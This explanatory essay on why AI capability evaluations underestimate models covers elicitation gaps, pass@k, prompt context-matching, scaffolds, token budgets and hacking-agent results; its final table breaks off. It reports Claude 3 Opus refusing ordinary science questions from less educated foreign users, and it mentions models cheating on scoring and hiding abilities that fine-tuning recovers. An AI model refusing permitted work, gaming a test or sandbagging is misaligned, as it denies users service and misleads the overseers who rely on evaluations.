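# Underestimating what AI models can do, and why it matters for safety

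## What a test shows and what a model can do

People underestimate an AI model when they believe it can do less than it can, usually because of a test. Someone gives the model a set of tasks, counts how many it completes, and takes the count as a measure of its ability. AI companies and governments use such tests to judge whether a model could help a novice make a weapon or break into a computer network. They use that judgment to decide whether the company should release the model, and with what safeguards. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the instructions were unclear, that the model had no suitable tools, or that it ran out of computing time. Some tests also make models appear to have abilities they lack.

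### From training to a test score

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a score to every token, a word or part of a word, that might come next. The scores depend on numbers inside the function called weights, which are adjusted during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a broad range of information but can only continue the text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. Developers train it on examples of the behaviour they want, and they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, judging them by human preferences or, in mathematics and code, by whether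 the answer is correct.

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but almost everything else about a test can vary. The prompt is the text the model receives, including the question and any instructions, examples or documents. A sampling procedure picks each next token from the model's scores, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. For example, it might run the code the model writes and return the error messages. The inference budget is the amount of computing, usually measured in tokens, that the model may use on a task.

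In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its weights and architecture and treat everything else as background conditions. They compare these conditions to the lighting in a room where a man sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries. He makes more mistakes in poor light, but his skill hasn't changed.

Small changes of this kind can reverse a result. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the team first believed that its extra training had lowered its models' scores on commonsense questions by 3.0 percentage points. When it repeated the same 300 questions and asked for only the letter of the answer, it found a gain of 1.7 points instead and withdrew the finding. The letter-only format did not work well on every test, though. On logic questions, it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below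 the 33% expected from guessing.

The amount of computation matters in a similar way. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experimental model that had to fill in the missing word in a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few steps of internal computation, the model predicted "jars". With more steps and the same weights, it predicted "glow sticks". Awkward test formats seem to lower the scores of weak models most. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compares more and less demanding ways of testing the same knowledge, and finds the largest differences in models with fewer parameters and less training data.

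Measured performance is what a model did in a particular test, with a particular prompt, set of tools and budget. Capability is what it can do under the best conditions that someone could realistically give it. Cognitive scientists make a similar distinction between performance and competence, and Millière and Rathkopf define competence in terms of ideal conditions. The definition of capability used here is narrower, because it excludes a perfect prompt that nobody would ever find.

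How much effort counts as realistic depends on who might use the model and for what. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends that a score reflect what the model could do after "plausible amounts" of further work, since users of a popular model will try many approaches and a thief could retrain a stolen one. METR asks testers to fix "spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a model that submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, and honest efforts to improve it have not helped, testers can count the failure as real. METR calls these recommendations informed guesses, and telling the two kinds of failure apart takes some judgement.

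### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to show its full ability, by prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. The elicitation gap measures how much a given test missed for want of that work:

G = max S(m, e) − S(m, e₀)

Here m is the model, and e is a setup, meaning one complete choice of prompt, tools, scaffold, sampling procedure and compute. S(m, e) is the model's score under that setup, for example the percentage of tasks it completes. The testers used setup e₀. The maximum runs over every setup within a stated budget, which may limit tokens, money or engineers' time.

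If e₀ is among those setups, G cannot be negative, because the best result across them is at least as high as the result with e₀. G is zero when no setup within the budget beats the one tested. G could be negative only if the test had used something outside the budget, such as ten times the permitted tokens.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, a commercial one. If these were the only two setups within the budget, a test with the standard scaffold would have an elicitation gap of 9.5 points, and a test with Claude Code would have none. The gap therefore depends on the model, the test and the budget, so a claim that "the model has an elicitation gap of ten points" is incomplete unless it specifies the test and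 the budget.

Its size varies a great deal. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models under three scaffolds on questions that call for web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points on the harder questions, once Starace had set aside runs that a software defect had spoiled. For GPT-5.5 the spread was only 4 to 6 points. (The simplest scaffold also had a somewhat different set of tools, so the design of the scaffold may not explain all of the difference.)

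Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models under three scaffolds and found spreads of 2 and 8 points in pass rate, but much larger differences in token use. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the Goose scaffold passed 48% of tasks and used about 28,000 tokens per task solved, while OpenCode passed 50% and used about 1.1 million. A modest token budget would exclude OpenCode from the maximum, but G would hardly change.

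Nobody can compute G exactly. Testers can try only a few of the endless possible setups, so they may miss the best one and report too small a gap. They may also report too large a gap, because the highest of several noisy scores is often a lucky one. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by 27 points, but this was a difference of only four tasks out of 15, and the paper estimates the noise from running each task only once at about two tasks. A sensible precaution, which is part of METR's procedure, is to develop the setup on one group of tasks and take the score from another.

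### Why success and failure carry different weight

On 17 July 2020, Gwern (2020), an independent writer with early access to OpenAI's GPT-3, reminded other users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Most of the failures Gwern had seen from GPT-3 went away after a change of prompt or settings. In a longer essay, Gwern argued that what matters is whether any prompt works, and gave a vocabulary benchmark as an example. GPT-3 scored below chance on it in OpenAI's own paper, but later scored above 70% with better prompting.

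A single success under a realistic setup shows that a model can do a task, but proving that it can't would require testing every realistic setup, which is impossible. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities in its first published test. Under a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

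Strictly, "never an upper bound" is correct, but a failure is still evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the evidence is stronger the harder the testers tried to elicit it. Suppose that a test would detect an ability half the time if the model had it, and that a model without the ability always fails. A failure then halves the odds that the model has the ability. If careful elicitation raises the detection rate to 95%, a failure cuts the odds to a twentieth of what they were before the test.

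On misuse, Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that if 100 full-time contractors cannot get dangerous help out of a model, a lone terrorist with less skill and less time probably cannot either, at least until someone publishes better methods. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that current testers are better than the attackers they stand in for. They also point out that an AI system acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester had brought out. A human team's failures are much weaker evidence about that risk.

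*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that passing a single test does not establish a capacity any more than failing one disproves it. The man with the vases might have guessed, or seen these vases before with their labels on, or sorted them by wear, which happens to match their age in this collection. A model can likewise succeed by luck, by repeating an answer from its training data, or by cheating, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring. The computer scientist Ernest Davis tested a prompt that was supposed to show that GPT-3 could recognise nonsense questions, and found that the prompt also led it to dismiss some sensible ones. So a success proves an ability only when the tester can rule out such explanations, which is easier when the model has produced a working piece of software than when it has answered a multiple-choice question.

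### Repeated attempts

Because sampling is random, a model may be able to do a task and still fail at it most of the time. Researchers describe this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. For a single problem, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) sets out, this gives

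pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt (p = 0.05) and makes 50 independent attempts (k = 50), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^50, or about 0.08, so the model has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who ran the task only once would have a 95% chance of seeing the model fail.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. Its chance of success varied widely between problems. On one of them it was 0.5% per attempt, which by the formula gives roughly 39% over 100 attempts.

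In practice p is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. With p = 0.05, a tester who makes 20 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing no successes and would then estimate pass@50 as zero. Chen and colleagues avoid this bias by making n attempts, with n ≥ k, and counting the correct ones, c. Their estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt.

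A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt worked. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when Chen and colleagues used the problems' own tests to pick from 100 attempts, but 44.5% when they picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability. An attacker trying to break into a computer finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, though a failed attempt may raise an alarm. Someone who asks for a research plan may have no quick way to check it. Pass@k loses its meaning on questions that can be guessed, since a random guesser with 50 tries at a four-option question is almost certain to be right at least once.

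### Three claims about underestimation

Writers who warn that people underestimate AI may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

One claim is that tests understate what models can do, meaning that the gap G is often large on the tests people rely on. Comparisons of the same model under different setups provide direct evidence on this, and the results so far are mixed. They range from Starace's 28-point difference to differences that Vats and Golev mostly could not distinguish from zero.

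Another claim is that people believe models are less capable than they are. An observer can have an accurate test score and still underrate the model by treating every failure as a real limit and every success as a trick. Millière and Rathkopf contend that researchers use the distinction between competence and performance almost exclusively to question models' successes rather than their failures. They suspect the motive is a reasonable wish to avoid attributing human qualities to software. There is also evidence against a general bias toward underrating models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which tests before release often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice, so anyone who trusted those tests would overrate the system.

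The remaining claim is that underestimation is itself a hazard. Underestimating a model can lead people to release it with too few safeguards, leave some harmful uses untested, or prepare for slower progress than they will get. A post on the forum LessWrong makes a version of this claim in its title, *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*. A capability overhang is ability that existing models have but nobody has yet found or used. One commenter doubted that the overhang in coding was large, and guessed that even a determined effort to improve scaffolds would raise scores less than the step from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 4 had.

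The hazard also depends on the decision at stake. A 20-point error does no harm if the developer would have acted the same way on either score, but a two-point error can matter if the two scores fall on opposite sides of a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer has committed to add safeguards.

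## How a model's answers take on the level of skill in the prompt

A test can miss an ability because its prompt looks like the work of someone who lacks that ability. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what comes next in a document, whether or not the document is good. If the first half of a student's essay is muddled, the second half probably is too, so a model that predicted a brilliant second half would usually be wrong. The model therefore learns context-matching, which means producing work of the quality and kind that its prompt implies.

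*Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, describes a language model as a simulator of how texts unfold. In a story from the essay, retold on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a user asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a "super-smart AI" would answer it and got a good one. On janus's reading, the model was only continuing a text each time. The second text was about a clever AI answering a question, so a clever answer was the natural continuation.

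### A mixture of authors

The idea has a simple mathematical form. Sort everyone who might have written a given prompt into types of author. Then

P(answer | context) = Σ P(author | context) · P(answer | author, context)

The sum is over types of author. P(author | context) is the probability that an author of this type wrote the prompt, and P(answer | author, context) is the probability that such an author would then write this answer. The equation follows from the rules of probability and holds for any body of text. The further claim that language models' predictions roughly follow it implies that signs of skill or carelessness in the prompt change the answer. This claim doesn't require the network to contain a list of authors.

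Suppose every author is either skilled, and solves a certain problem 90% of the time, or unskilled, and solves it 10% of the time. If the prompt only states the problem, there is a 20% probability that its author is skilled, so the model succeeds 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of the time.

Now a tester adds careful, correct work that a skilled author is 16 times as likely to write as an unskilled one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a skilled author rise from 1:4 to 16:4, or 80%. The model now succeeds 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. A tester who used only the bare prompt would have underrated the model by at least 48 points.

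More generally, let q be the probability that the author is skilled, and let s and u be the success rates of skilled and unskilled authors. The model's success rate is u + q(s − u), and a new prompt that moves q from q₁ to q₂ changes it by (q₂ − q₁)(s − u). A prompt therefore matters only if it shifts q and skill affects success on the problem. A second clue as strong as the one in the example would raise q to 98% and success to 89%, but no clue of this kind could raise success above s, which is 90% in the example.

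That ceiling depends on the model, because s is the model's success rate when it imitates a skilled author. A prompt that implies a great chemist is writing cannot give the model chemistry it never learned. But predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Someone can write a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors, by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model predicting the factors gets the product first, so it has to factorise. A model may therefore have abilities beyond those of the people it imitates.

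Each token a model writes also becomes part of the context for its later predictions. A careless first line therefore makes the text look more like the work of an unskilled author, which makes further mistakes more likely.

### Flawed code in the prompt

Chen and colleagues tested for this in their programming model, Codex. They took 30 programming problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each, such as a count that was off by one. They then gave Codex 158 problems in three ways: after three correct solutions to other problems, after three buggy ones, or with no solutions before them. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones. When the researchers added a comment asking for correct code even if the earlier code had bugs, the gap narrowed only a little.

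The comparison is fair because the correct and buggy solutions show the same format and the same kind of task. The bugs were also in finished functions that Codex did not need to use. Chen and colleagues considered whether Codex did worse because the input was unusual, but thought this was unlikely to be a large factor because Codex was trained on public GitHub code, which contains many similar mistakes.

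The gap between the two kinds of prompt grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, reports that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples. It classes the result as unwanted imitation, because buggy code in the training data tends to be followed by more buggy code. The formula gives two possible reasons for the widening gap. A larger model may be better at telling careless code from careful code, which moves q further, and it may imitate skilled programmers better, which raises s. If so, a careless prompt hides the most skill in the strongest models, whereas the awkward test formats that Hu and Frank studied lower the scores of the weakest models most.

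*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a far larger drop, though context-matching may explain little of it. Four small code models had to complete partly written functions. When the existing code was sound, they solved 41.1% to 54.9% of one set of problems at the first attempt. When it contained a potential bug, they solved 0.5% to 3.1%, fewer than the 3.9% to 9.3% they solved with no existing code at all. But the flaw was in the function the model had to complete, so a model that overlooked it and wrote good code from there would still fail. The paper offers a similar conjecture, that the models ignore small changes in the code and have seen few examples of good programmers working around a bug.

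### Chess

Chess seems well suited to studying context-matching, because game records often list the players' ratings. In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Users soon found that it played chess well. In an early estimate, one user rated it at about 1800, above roughly four in five players on the website Lichess. That user had previously reported that GPT could not play chess, but now concluded that this was true only of the chat models.

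In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the game as a record in standard chess notation. A header listed the players' ratings as 2900 and 2800, about as high as any human has reached. Carlini thought the stated ratings mattered "not that much", although they seem an ideal way to imply skilled players. Carlini gave no figures for play with and without them. The training data may be part of the reason. OpenAI has said that GPT-4's data included games filtered for players rated above 1800. If the same was true of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the model had few examples of weak play to imitate, so the header would have made little difference.

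In November 2024 the blogger dynomight had a range of language models play against the chess program Stockfish on an easy setting. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that every model received the same prompt, which described the model as a chess grandmaster. Only GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played well.

Dynomight soon had a partial explanation. As Willison (2024) summarised it in *21st November 2024*, something about recasting the game as a chat conversation made the moves much worse. Dynomight then gave GPT-4o three examples and had it repeat all the moves so far before choosing the next one. With those changes it came close to the older model's level.

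GPT-4o could therefore play much better chess than it did with an ordinary chat prompt, which is a clear elicitation gap. It is less clear whether the improvement came from the level of skill in the prompt. Writing out the moves makes the conversation more like a game record, which might help simply because the model learned chess from game records, regardless of how well the players played. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the notation fixed and changing only the ratings.

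### Users who seem less educated

A prompt can also hint at who is asking. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that models gave less accurate answers to users who said they were very uneducated than to those who said they were very educated. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, note that the 2022 study used only one set of questions and tested models that were not publicly available. It also reported no baseline, so readers could not tell whether one group got worse answers than usual or the other got better ones.

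Poole-Dayan and her co-authors gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography of the user in front. In one experiment they wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in the user's education. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on SciQ, a set of 1,000 school-level science questions.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
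|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Only Claude's results look much like context-matching. GPT-4's score hardly changed, although in another experiment, with different biographies, it fell by two or three points for less educated users. Llama's score fell with every biography, and almost as much for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so any extra text seems to have lowered it.

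Part of Claude's drop came from refusals, which count against the score. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Some of its replies, however, came close to literally matching the context. It answered one villager in broken English and, on a question about investing, wrote as though it were the villager: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters."

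Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest other causes in post-training. People with little knowledge of a subject may have rated answers highly if they agreed with what those people already believed, and training may have discouraged the model from answering users it might mislead. The researchers acknowledge that many of the biographies are caricatures written by a language model, which may exaggerate the effect.

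### What post-training changes

The mixture formula describes base models best. Post-training gives a model a default level of skill, because it doesn't reward clumsy answers, even to clumsily worded questions. In the example, post-training raises q before the tester writes a prompt, and it may also make q harder for the prompt to change.

Suppose it raises q to 95%. The model now succeeds 86% of the time on a bare prompt, and even a perfect prompt can add only four points. A bad prompt can have a much larger effect. If an unskilled author is 16 times as likely as a skilled one to write the prompt, q falls to 54% and the success rate to 53%. So if assistants still match their context at all, signs of expertise should improve their answers very little, and signs of incompetence should hurt them more.

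The default level of skill can also be too low for some tasks. Even after post-training, GPT-4o played chess far below its best in an ordinary conversation.

### Telling a model that it is an expert

Many prompting guides recommend opening with a line such as "You are an expert physicist". *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on four families of models with 2,410 factual questions. Overall, adding a role did not improve accuracy, and the effect of any particular role was largely random.

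Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that telling a model it is an expert can make it less accurate. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly reasoned that only a double one totals less than 3, and answered 35/36. With a maths expert persona, it wrongly counted nine outcomes that total less than 3.

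The same personas improved some other kinds of work. On open-ended tasks that another model graded out of ten, long personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science questions, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to format and tone. The science persona added no knowledge, but it led to answers structured the way the grader preferred. The researchers suggest that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

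Hu and colleagues also tested two models trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Any persona raised these models' scores on reasoning, coding and science, and an expert in the relevant field did no better than a random one. They conclude that the gains came from the extra text rather than the expertise.

These results count against a simple version of context-matching, in which a model performs at whatever level the prompt names. They fit better with the mixture formula, which depends on how much more likely a skilled author is than an unskilled one to have written the prompt. Anyone can type "I am an expert", and real experts seldom begin that way. Three correct programs are much better evidence of skill, because an unskilled programmer would struggle to write them. This explanation remains a guess, because no experiment here directly compares claims of expertise with correct programs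 on the same model.

### How much survives in newer models

The wording of a prompt can still greatly affect how often a model answers a particular question correctly. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 PhD-level science questions, repeating each question 100 times with each version of the prompt. They compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". On some questions, GPT-4o's rate of correct answers differed by about 60 percentage points between the two. The polite version did better on some questions and the command on others, so the difference over the whole test was too small to distinguish from chance.

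Removing an instruction about the format of the answer had a clearer effect on the share of questions that GPT-4o got right on all 100 attempts, which fell by 8.6 percentage points. The share it got right on most attempts hardly changed. A tester who uses one wording can therefore get a reasonable average for the whole test and still be badly wrong about a particular task, which matters if that task is dangerous.

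Descriptions of the user affect a model's answers more than politeness does, although the effect varies a lot between models. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put short self-descriptions before factual questions, along with an instruction to answer accurately and objectively. When the description was irrelevant to the question, Claude 3 Sonnet's score on the trivia test TriviaQA fell from 87.6% to 60.0%, while its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went from 92.8% to 92.3%. On biomedical research questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still lost nine points, while Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 lost three or four.

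Few of these losses look like the model imitating the user's level of skill. Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know an answer that it had given correctly without the description. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. It took on the user's identity in only 35.

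The researchers also varied the user's apparent expertise directly. On graduate-level science questions, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 37.8% for senior experts and 33.0% for school-level users, as context-matching would predict. On the biomedical questions, it scored lower for the experts (44.6%) than for the school-level users (49.2%). Reading level had a more consistent effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower for the weakest readers than for the strongest, by about one point on the biomedical questions and about five points on the graduate-level ones.

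Skill does not explain a much larger drop in the same model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 31.5% with no description of the user, 14.5% when the user was described as believing everything they read, and 16.0% when the user was described as a sceptic who demanded evidence from primary sources. Such a demand does not suggest incompetence, so the model cannot have been matching the user's ability in both cases.

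In these tests of assistants, signs of skill or education usually shift accuracy by a few points, and not always in the expected direction. Claude 3 Opus's 26-point drop for one biography is the main exception. The strongest systems of late 2026 are much more capable than any of the models tested, and their accuracy may shift even less. But most of these experiments described a person to the model, whereas the Codex experiment showed it flawed work. A coding agent today may spend hours working on a badly written program, reading other people's mistakes and its own. Repeating the Codex experiment under those conditions would reveal more about context-matching than another trial of expert personas.

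## What better prompts, tools and computing budgets add

A tester can write the prompt more carefully, and can also give the model tools, a better scaffold, more attempts, more room to reason or further training. Some of these changes take a few extra lines of text, while others make every answer a hundred times more expensive.

### A common scale for different gains

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a vocabulary test are hard to compare. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed such gains as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. When a tool or other improvement raises the score of a model trained with compute C from p to p*, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the improvement would need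 to reach p*.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters and no tools, on factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute. If training Toolformer took one unit of compute, matching its score without tools would take more than 20 units, so C′ and the gain are both more than 20. The fine-tuning took about a thousandth of a unit.

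The table gives one of their estimates for each kind of improvement.

| Lever | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | A few solved problems in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of test | 0.1% | Unchanged |
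| Scaffold | LATS, a coding agent | Over 10 on a programming test | None | 80 times |
| Repeated attempts | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Longer reasoning | Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning | Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10% | Unchanged |

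Davidson and colleagues took these numbers from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single one. The scale can also mislead, because a calculator might match 20 times the compute in arithmetic but do nothing for translation. The extra compute would probably have improved both. Developers have since built several of these techniques into their models, so a tester today could not expect to add the 2023 gains on top.

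### Worked examples, tools and scaffolds

Worked examples, such as the three that improved GPT-4o's chess, show a model the format and method of a good answer. They need no engineering, but the model has to process them again with every question. A model can use tools for work it does badly, such as exact arithmetic, and can check its own work by running code. The scaffold controls what the model sees after each step and how many steps it gets.

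An expensive agent is not always a better one. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* compares two agents on a web-browsing test. One, built on Claude Sonnet 4, cost $1,577 to test and scored 40%. The other, built on GPT-5, cost $171 and scored 42%. (The models differ as well as the scaffolds, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference in cost.)

Palisade Research showed how much a few simple changes can add. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 high-school-level hacking puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text. The team that made the test reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40. Google DeepMind later reported 24 out of 81 for Gemini 1.0, and another group reached 72 out of 100 with specially built interactive tools. Palisade's *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 81 out of 85, or 95%.

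Their agent was simple. GPT-4o wrote down a thought before each command, and a second model, o1-preview, wrote a plan partway through. The agent had up to 30 steps, five attempts at each puzzle, some extra software and a strict format for its commands. No single part accounts for the jump from the earlier results. When the researchers removed one part at a time, the agent still solved 78 puzzles without the plan, 78 without the extra software, 77 with 10 steps instead of 30, and 73 without the strict format.

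Part of that jump comes from how the results were compared. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 puzzles, most of which needed web pages that were no longer available. If the group that solved 72 had failed all 15, its score on the remaining puzzles would have been 85%. The earlier teams also used different models. Some answers were probably in the training data, because the agent occasionally gave the answer to a different puzzle. When the researchers told it to answer without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those puzzles may have been easy.

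Comparing results from a single model avoids most of these problems. GPT-4o solved 30% of the 85 puzzles with the original agent and one attempt, and 83% with an early version of the new agent. It could use any answers it had memorised both times. The original test therefore missed most of what GPT-4o could do on these puzzles.

### Repeated attempts

Another attempt takes about as much computing as the first and requires no new design. On InterCode-CTF, giving the original agent ten attempts instead of one raised GPT-4's score from 47% to 62% and GPT-4o's from 30% to 50%.

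McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied a version of this in which the model keeps its earlier work. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They let six models submit up to 999 answers in a single run and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. Compared with counting only the first answer, this raised scores by 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields.

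The model was told whether each answer was correct in half of the runs, and only that its answer had been saved in the other half. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Feedback lets a model rule out a wrong answer and try another.

Counting any correct answer favors the runs without feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in those runs, scores fell on most of the tests. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

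### Longer reasoning and larger token budgets

In 2023, testers got a model to reason for longer by asking it to think step by step. Current models do this without being asked, and agents can work for hours, so testers now control the length of reasoning mostly through the token limit.

In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular gave recent models much larger token budgets than usual on private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

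In AISI's illustration, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might score 30% with 50 million. That gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings of the token budget averages about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. At the 50-million-token limit, an average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. An attacker could easily afford that, but a tester who runs 100 tasks five times each would spend about $5,000 on one model.

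McFadyen and colleagues found that a larger computing budget helped much more in some subjects than in others. The table compares the usual limit on five tests with the limit they used. Where published limits vary, the table shows the highest.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Still rising at the new limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six models |
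| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some models |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Some models |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The gains depend heavily on which limit counts as usual. Some published tests on TerminalBench stop at about 0.9 million tokens, and they understate performance by far more than the table suggests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it is based on only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

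AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, which would explain the flat result in medicine. Longer tasks also need more tokens. In the successful runs that used the fewest tokens on software and hacking tasks, a job that takes a person a minute took thousands of tokens, an hour's job took millions, and a week's job billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

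### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the only one of these methods that changes the model's weights. It usually takes less than 1% of the original training compute, and the fine-tuned model is often no more expensive to run. But it requires suitable data and either a copy of the weights or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service.

The effects of fine-tuning can be very uneven. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the training that turned GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT improved its ability to follow instructions as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have, but brought no improvement on many other language tests. Researchers have also used fine-tuning to recover abilities that they had deliberately hidden in a model. But fine-tuning can teach new abilities too, so a higher score afterwards does not show that the original model already had the skill.

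### How a fixed budget can rank models wrongly

A larger budget helps some models more than others. In FrontierML, a test that Induction Labs published in October 2026, an agent has $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data, and must build a machine-learning system for each of 21 tasks. Clark's *Import AI 481* (2026) reports the results at $10 and $200, and EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) adds Claude Opus 5.5's score at $50.

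| | $10 | $50 | $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 56.0 | – | 66.1 |
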